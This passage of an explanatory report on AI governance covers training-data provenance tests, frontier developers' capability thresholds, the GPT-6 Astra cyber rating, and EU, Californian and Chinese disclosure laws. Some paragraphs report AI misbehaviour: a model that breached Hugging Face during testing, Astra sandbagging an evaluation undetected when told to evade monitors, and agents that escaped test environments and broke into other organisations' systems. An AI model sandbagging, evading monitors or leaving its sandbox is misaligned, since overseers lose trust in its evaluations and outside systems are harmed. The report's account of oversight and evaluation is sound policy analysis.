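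Even so, when the test was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen documents, it detected only 3.8 per cent of those the model had seen once. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of a publisher's 1,000 articles. The test would correctly flag about four of them and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so most of the flagged articles would not have been used in training. Banaei and colleagues raised the detection rate to 31.4 per cent by refining the score and setting a separate threshold for each type of source, but they added these analyses after fixing their original plan. The test began to detect most inserted papers when the number of copies reached somewhere between four and eight.

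Whole collections are much easier to detect, because small effects add up. With the ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which outsiders are more likely to have, the test needed 87 pairs. The owner also needs similar documents that the developer definitely didn't use.

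Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given document, is hard to use as evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a convincing accusation needs a known false-alarm rate. To calculate one, the document's owner would have to know how the same model would behave without the document, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out. Unpublished drafts are not a safe comparison either, because other people may quote or discuss an article once it is published, and the model may learn about it from them.

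Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a random marker instead. A publisher could draw a nine-digit number at random and include it in an article before publication. Later, it would check how well the model predicts that number compared with all the other possible numbers. If the model never saw the marker, then:

probability that the marker ranks among the best *k* ≤ *k* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of possible markers. With a billion possible markers, the chance that the inserted one ranks in the top ten by luck is at most one in 100 million. The coin flips in Banaei and colleagues' experiment serve the same purpose, since chance alone determined which document the model saw. But the publisher has to add the marker before anyone collects the article, and a developer might remove it while cleaning the data. For older work, a long passage that the model reproduces word for word is better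 evidence, because such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Synthetic and distilled data

All of these methods have trouble with synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. Suppose one company trains a model on a newspaper's archive. A second company asks that model 100,000 questions and trains its own model on the answers, a form of distillation. The second company's manifest can be complete and accurate without mentioning the newspaper. A hash tree could prove that none of the articles was in its dataset, although its model may have learned facts or phrasing from them. If the newspaper later won an order to remove its work, the second company would search its records and find nothing to remove.

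Synthetic data was already common in 2023. Mahari and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use contained it, compared with under 14 per cent of the others. OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, accounted for 12.3 per cent of the licences they recorded. It is disputed whether those terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated. Later licences can also omit earlier restrictions. Mahari and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a programming model licensed for commercial use even though its developers had trained it on OpenAI output with a commercial restriction.

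Better records can repair part of the chain. The second company could use the "generation method" and "lineage" fields to record which model wrote the answers, its version and the questions. A bill of materials could then link the two models, but tracing the data further would still depend on the first company's records, which it may keep secret. Much synthetic text also reaches training data unlabeled because people post it online as ordinary writing. A crawler that collects it will record the web page as the source.

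## 2023 to 2026: developers classify their own models, and laws build on it

Regulators can use training compute to identify which models deserve attention, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it. The companies that build the most advanced models do much of that testing themselves, and since 2023 they have published policies that classify their models by dangerous capability. These policies describe abilities that could lead to great harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company will add once a model has them.

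Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by a co-developer of the idea, explains that one aim was to create urgency, because a company that has declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections has a strong reason to get them ready.

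### Three sets of levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In each area a model can reach one of two levels, High or Critical. OpenAI generally adds safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Before a new frontier model's first outside release, Google runs "early warning evaluations", giving the model suitable tools and extra computation so as not to underestimate its capabilities. An alert threshold is meant to flag a model that could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is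 acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and that could plausibly sabotage it. The fourth, on automated research, is the most measurable. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

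| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plans and carries out a novel attack on such targets from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold |
| AI research | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled assistant | Top level: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress |
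| Response | Safeguards before release, and during development if Critical | Safety case and a recommended level of security | Planned protections and a published risk analysis |

Developers define their levels differently, so a model that OpenAI would call Critical for its hacking ability would cross no specific threshold in Anthropic's policy. Classifying a model also takes judgment beyond its test scores, because someone has to decide what counts as "many" systems or "severe" harm. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

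### What the companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the second list if its competitors don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

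Anthropic tightened its reporting at the same time, and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering its public models and some it uses only internally. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

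GovAI welcomed the reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It preferred an honest statement of constraints to promises the company wouldn't keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026 for risks that are significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, counted this tier and a higher security standard as improvements, but called the new one-paragraph governance section thin. Google's policy also lets it treat its own release as adding little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If each company reasoned this way about the others, the total risk would still grow.

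OpenAI's 2025 revision removed the Low and Medium levels and the persuasion category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to both changes, partly because the lower levels had helped outsiders compare models. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model, and sixteen months later OpenAI thought it might have such a model.

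### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI also required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation monitored.

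Another OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Classifying models by capability has this basic weakness because the safeguards depend on an estimate that may be too low.

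OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because information about those flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.

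Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. These results are close to the Critical definition, although it takes some judgement to infer from one browser and one operating system that the model could attack "many" critical systems.

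OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, the model refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to deal with the requests that the model does not refuse.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that when testers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor overall. But a future model that did this without being instructed to could be placed in too low a risk class.

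The UK AI Security Institute provided an outside check in December with *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which tested both models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation.

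The AI Security Institute said the results were a sign of how rapidly cyber capability had advanced since April 2026. The results also fit the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about carrying out a novel attack from a general goal, because the models had to find their own route. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9 points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' capability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

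The institute published its results three months after Astra's release, and they were consistent with the high rating OpenAI had already given the model. A government test would matter more if a company had rated a model too low, but the public might have been using that model for months before the results came out.

### From a promise in Seoul to the EU's code

Companies made their first joint promise to governments about these policies in May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. There was no penalty for breaking the promise.

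*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which the evaluation organisation METR surveys 12 policies, shows that companies followed through unevenly. All 12 policies address accountability and how the company will update the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The other four belong to Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all signed in Seoul. Only seven policies cover capability elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Without it, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

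The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turned many of the same ideas into a way of complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that signs the chapter agrees to write a safety framework, identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, reduce them, protect the model against theft, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The remaining commitments cover internal responsibility, serious incidents and record-keeping.

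The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines its own tiers, usually by capability, and explains why it considers a given tier acceptable.

The code also requires a company to have independent outside evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Few organisations can do this work, so companies could have used the second exception fairly often.

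OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements and show the AI Office how it does so.

The code has already changed what at least one company classifies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices matched the EU code and Californian law. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its policy a year earlier.

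### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set capability levels itself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

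Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send summaries to the state of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but the state amended it to follow California's law more closely. The table compares the two laws with the EU's rules for systemic-risk models.

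| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Main documents | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | Public framework and a public report for each new model | Public framework |
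| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A $1 million penalty under the American laws would hardly affect such a company's finances, so those laws depend more on publicity and on how a court might treat a broken promise in a later lawsuit.

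### The EU begins to enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or carried systemic risk, prepared the documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so he saw the process from their side.

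The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. These channels could matter as much as the formal requests, because an outsider who reads only a provider's documents may not know what to ask for.

On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

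The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The companies could argue that they meant to test in a closed environment, and that an accidental escape doesn't turn this into real-world testing. The Commission could reply that the systems the agents broke into were real. It could also argue that some duties apply before release, because its own guidelines say a provider may have to give notice of a systemic-risk model before training begins. If the lawyers are right, the EU could punish a company for poor safeguards on a released model but not on an unreleased one that causes the same damage.

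### Who should set the thresholds

Martino Lena objects that the AI Office must enforce definitions it has little power over. The code specifies when a provider must disclose and justify its decisions, but largely leaves the provider to decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough.

One of her examples comes from the tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a capability test, testers couldn't be sure whether it was able to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which reduces the chance of overlooking a dangerous ability. A company that counted them as failures could put an identical model in a lower class. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator publish a list of such choices and have every provider disclose what it chose. This would make the companies easier to compare without dictating their choices.

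The argument for letting companies draft the first rules is that they know the most. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that policymakers may lock in bad rules if they set detailed ones early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

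The Astra case gives this argument some support. OpenAI had the model, the computing power and the security experts to test it before release, and it gave its own model an unfavourable rating that delayed the product. But this is only one case, and outsiders can more easily see a rating that a company publishes than one it should have given and didn't.

The ratings of company policies are less encouraging. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored how well companies managed risk. Anthropic came first with 35 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent, Meta with 22 per cent and Google DeepMind with 20 per cent. The companies with the most knowledge had evidently not put enough of it into their policies to satisfy independent assessors. The policies have changed since then, and any score depends on the weights the assessors choose.

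SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their safety promises, but the companies decide what to promise. This gives them a reason to promise less or to use vaguer terms. In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic made its safety goals for the future "not hard commitments". It gave competition as its reason, so the law may have had nothing to do with the change. SB 53 also allows a developer to rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

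Companies can also keep the policy they are known for separate from the one the state enforces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. If either company broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy, California might have no violation to punish, although it could still act if the company had made false statements about the risk.

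## 2024 to 2026: laws that require disclosure of training data

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but another California law specifies which facts about their training data they must publish. The EU also requires a public summary of training data. China instead requires detailed records and numerical checks, and most of the results go to the regulator.

### The EU's template

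Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from this one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a model only retrieves while answering a question.

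The template has three sections. In the general information section, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the date it last collected data, and describes the languages covered. It also states how much data of each type it used, in very broad ranges. For text, the choices are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

The section on data sources is the longest, and the detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

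| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links where available, and a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and of what type | The rightsholders, the works and the terms |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
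| Pages it scraped | Its crawlers and how they behaved, the dates, the kinds of site and the top domains | The other domains and all individual pages |
| Data from its users | Whether it used any, and from which services | The data itself |
| Synthetic data | The models on the market that generated it, and information about any others | The data itself |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the provider's public data of that type. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 200 billion tokens unnamed.

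In the section on data processing, the provider explains how it respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU copyright law allows. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content. It does not have to list individual works or reveal the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

### Which websites appear

The provider lists the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that scraped 3 million domains would list 300,000, which would probably include a national newspaper but not an illustrator's personal site. If the illustrator posted drawings on a big platform, the list would show the platform's domain but not whose pages the provider took.

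The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but providers can refuse.

The domain list also covers only pages that the provider scraped itself or had scraped on its behalf. Pages from an existing archive such as Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so the provider can name the archive instead of listing domains. Outsiders can search Common Crawl for a website, but if the provider used only part of the archive, it only has to describe in general terms how it chose that part.

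Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary of their training data by the time they go on the EU market. For older models, providers have until 2 August 2027 and may omit information that they cannot find or that would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they explain why. This exception matters because developers trained many of the models now in copyright disputes before anyone required such records.

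The AI Office began sending providers formal requests for information in August 2026. It can check whether a summary is complete and fine the provider if it isn't, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work.

### The first summaries

The big developers were slow to publish the required summaries of training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched developers' websites, model repositories and search engines, and had found four summaries by 20 January 2026. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

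The researchers scored each document on 242 criteria, such as whether it gave the provider's contact details. Each criterion earned 1 if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. They weighted these scores by importance and averaged them into one score for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people could find and understand it). One researcher did the scoring and another checked it.

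| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about public datasets by stating that it follows the law on personal information. It omitted the section on user data.

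The good grades show that a small developer can complete the form properly, but not how much a reader can learn from it, because Blankvoort and colleagues skipped questions that did not apply. Bria trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost nothing, so it could earn an A for usefulness with a document that names no source. Blankvoort and colleagues also graded the documents without comparing them with the developers' data. Four summaries, mostly from developers that favour openness, are a poor basis for predicting what a company with more to hide will publish.

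### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which the governor signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has offered Californians a generative AI system since January 2022, whether free or paid, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the summary has to address:

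1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
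9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's list covers some facts that the EU's template leaves out, such as the date of first use. But the EU specifies how much detail each answer needs, while California mostly leaves this open. California has no equivalent of the EU's 10 per cent rule for domains, so a developer could try to satisfy the first topic with a phrase like "publicly available internet data".

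The published disclosures describe training data only in broad terms. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Popular AI also reports that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, also named only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures general, and OpenAI's "particularly so".

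Nobody yet knows whether such answers are enough. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. When Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor taken action against anyone.

### X.AI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It made three constitutional claims.

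The trade secret claim relies on the Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are valuable because rivals don't know them. For example, any developer of a legal AI model would think of using court websites, but one that found a less obvious archive would have an advantage until competitors learned of it. Since a trade secret is worthless once everyone knows it, xAI argues that forced publication amounts to a taking.

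Sokhansanj explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. This helps xAI, because AB 2013 covers models released more than two years before it became law. But xAI must also show that the law would force it to reveal a valuable secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without apparent difficulty.

xAI claims that California is violating its free speech rights by forcing it to speak. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state would need a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law would have to directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary. California wants a more lenient test that courts use for factual statements about products.

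xAI claims that California's law is too vague for developers to tell what it requires, since it doesn't define "dataset" or explain how general a "high-level summary" may be. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that the company asked whether it could list "the Internet" as a source or had to name particular websites.

xAI's vagueness claim is in tension with its trade secret claim. If "the Internet" is a sufficient answer, xAI loses no secrets by giving it. The trade secret claim is much stronger if the state can demand a list of websites, but then the disclosures that other companies have already posted may be unlawful. California could settle much of this by publishing an example of a sufficient disclosure.

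### The refusal of an injunction and the appeal

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the information. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for instance, might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

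On whether the law is too vague, the judge noted that a precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary" and that xAI itself used the word "dataset" with ease. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The ruling went against xAI, but in the extracts that The Volokh Conspiracy published, Bernal wrote that the company had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim. Further evidence might show that general summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than is necessary.

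xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The question before it is whether to block the law temporarily, and the lower court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime. Developers still have to comply.

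A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could affect laws well beyond those on training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws it could endanger, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an organisation supporting California, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean in the state's favour.

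The Ninth Circuit could also uphold only some of the twelve topics. In another case in November 2026, it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### China's sampling rules

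China's standards focus on the training data itself more than on public disclosure. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and kept much of its approach. The "T" marks a standard as voluntary, but providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. These documents set out what the assessment should cover.

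Under TC260-003, a provider assesses each source before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", as Chinese internet rules define those terms, the provider may not use the source. The provider checks again after collection and applies the same limit.

The provider must also have the licence for any open dataset, a valid contract for purchased data, a collection log for data it crawled itself, and proof of users' authorisation for their conversations. It may not collect pages whose owners have clearly refused, for example through robots.txt. Personal information requires consent or another legal basis.

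The finished dataset then has to pass two sampling tests. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must pass. Software checks at least 10 per cent of the dataset, and at least 98 per cent of those items must pass. An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, including inciting subversion of the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy.

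The human check is good at measuring the overall share of bad material. It allows up to 160 failures in a sample of 4,000 items. If 5 per cent of the dataset were bad, the sample would contain about 200 failures on average, and the dataset would fail more than 99 per cent of the time. But a dataset of 155 million documents could pass with 4 per cent of them bad, which is about 6 million documents.

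Sampling also does little to detect rare dangers. A random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss the 250 planted documents in the poisoning experiment. The software would scan about 25 of them, but a filter that searches for banned topics might not flag them.

The pass rates also combine very different criteria. A dataset can fail because it contains political speech that would be lawful elsewhere, so a foreign buyer can't treat a pass as evidence of safety as European or American regulators use the word.

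### What an outsider can find out

| | EU | California | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | Large public datasets and the top scraped domains, but not individual works | Whether the data includes protected material | Little; the provider holds the licences and contracts |
| Privacy | Whether the provider trained on its users' data, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information | Little; the provider holds the proof of consent |
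| Safety | A general account of how the provider removed illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | That a registered service went through an assessment |

For copyright, the EU's summary is the most useful of the three. A publisher that finds its domain on the list has a reason to investigate, though it can't prove that the provider used a particular article. California's question about protected material is much less useful, because any large collection of web text contains copyrighted work and nearly every developer must answer yes. The same is true of its question about personal information. TC260-003 recommends that providers publish a summary of the parts of their data that involve intellectual property and answer questions from third parties, but doesn't require either.

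All three are weak on safety. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this without transparency. But they couldn't tell from a summary as general as OpenAI's either. The EU's question covers content that is illegal under EU law, and a published virology paper that would help someone make a weapon is usually legal. Someone would have to search the data or examine the filters to find out whether a developer removed such papers.

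### Secrecy and confidential access

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this information from rivals. Finding, licensing and cleaning good data is expensive, and a company has less reason to pay for it if competitors can copy its list of sources. xAI also argues that consumers care about how well a model performs, not what went into it, so competitors would benefit most from disclosure.

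A model can do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Researchers supporting California raised this problem of "benchmark contamination" with the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A buyer who sees only the scores can't tell whether the model can solve new problems.

Companies also have a stronger case for keeping their exact mixture of sources secret than for hiding whether they trained on customers' conversations. The mixture could help a rival a great deal, while disclosing the use of conversations would help a rival much less and matters more to the customers. The EU's template broadly follows this distinction by letting companies keep the mixture secret but requiring them to say whether they trained on user data.

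Developers could instead give regulators the details in confidence. Sokhansanj points out that some AI laws direct disclosures to regulators instead of the public, and that SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Courts already use a form of confidential access. xAI's motion cites a protective order over training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that such data is a trade secret. The order also shows that people outside a company can examine its training data without making it public.

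Confidential access to training data would serve safety better than a public summary. An inspector could search the data for dangerous material, test the filters and check a developer's description against its files. Publishing the same details might help someone evade the filters. The inspector would need enough staff and computing power, and the public would have to trust the findings.

Confidential access would work less well on its own for copyright and privacy, because the people with a claim are scattered and must know they have one before they can act. If only a regulator sees the records, an illustrator depends on the regulator to notice her drawings and tell her, and the AI Office has already ruled out checking individual works.

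Making the European Commission's voluntary request procedure compulsory would serve rightsholders better. A provider would have to tell a newspaper whether it had trained on pages from the newspaper's domain, but would not have to give anyone the whole list of domains. Rivals would learn little from answers about single domains, especially if only a domain's owner could ask. An auditor could check a sample of the answers against the provider's records, because a provider that replied "no" to everyone would otherwise be hard to catch.

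## 2023 to 2026: who writes the standards, and why Europe's were late

The European Commission wrote the EU's template for training data summaries itself, but it asked two private standards organisations to write the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. Their joint committee took so long that the EU postponed the requirements.

### The candidate authors

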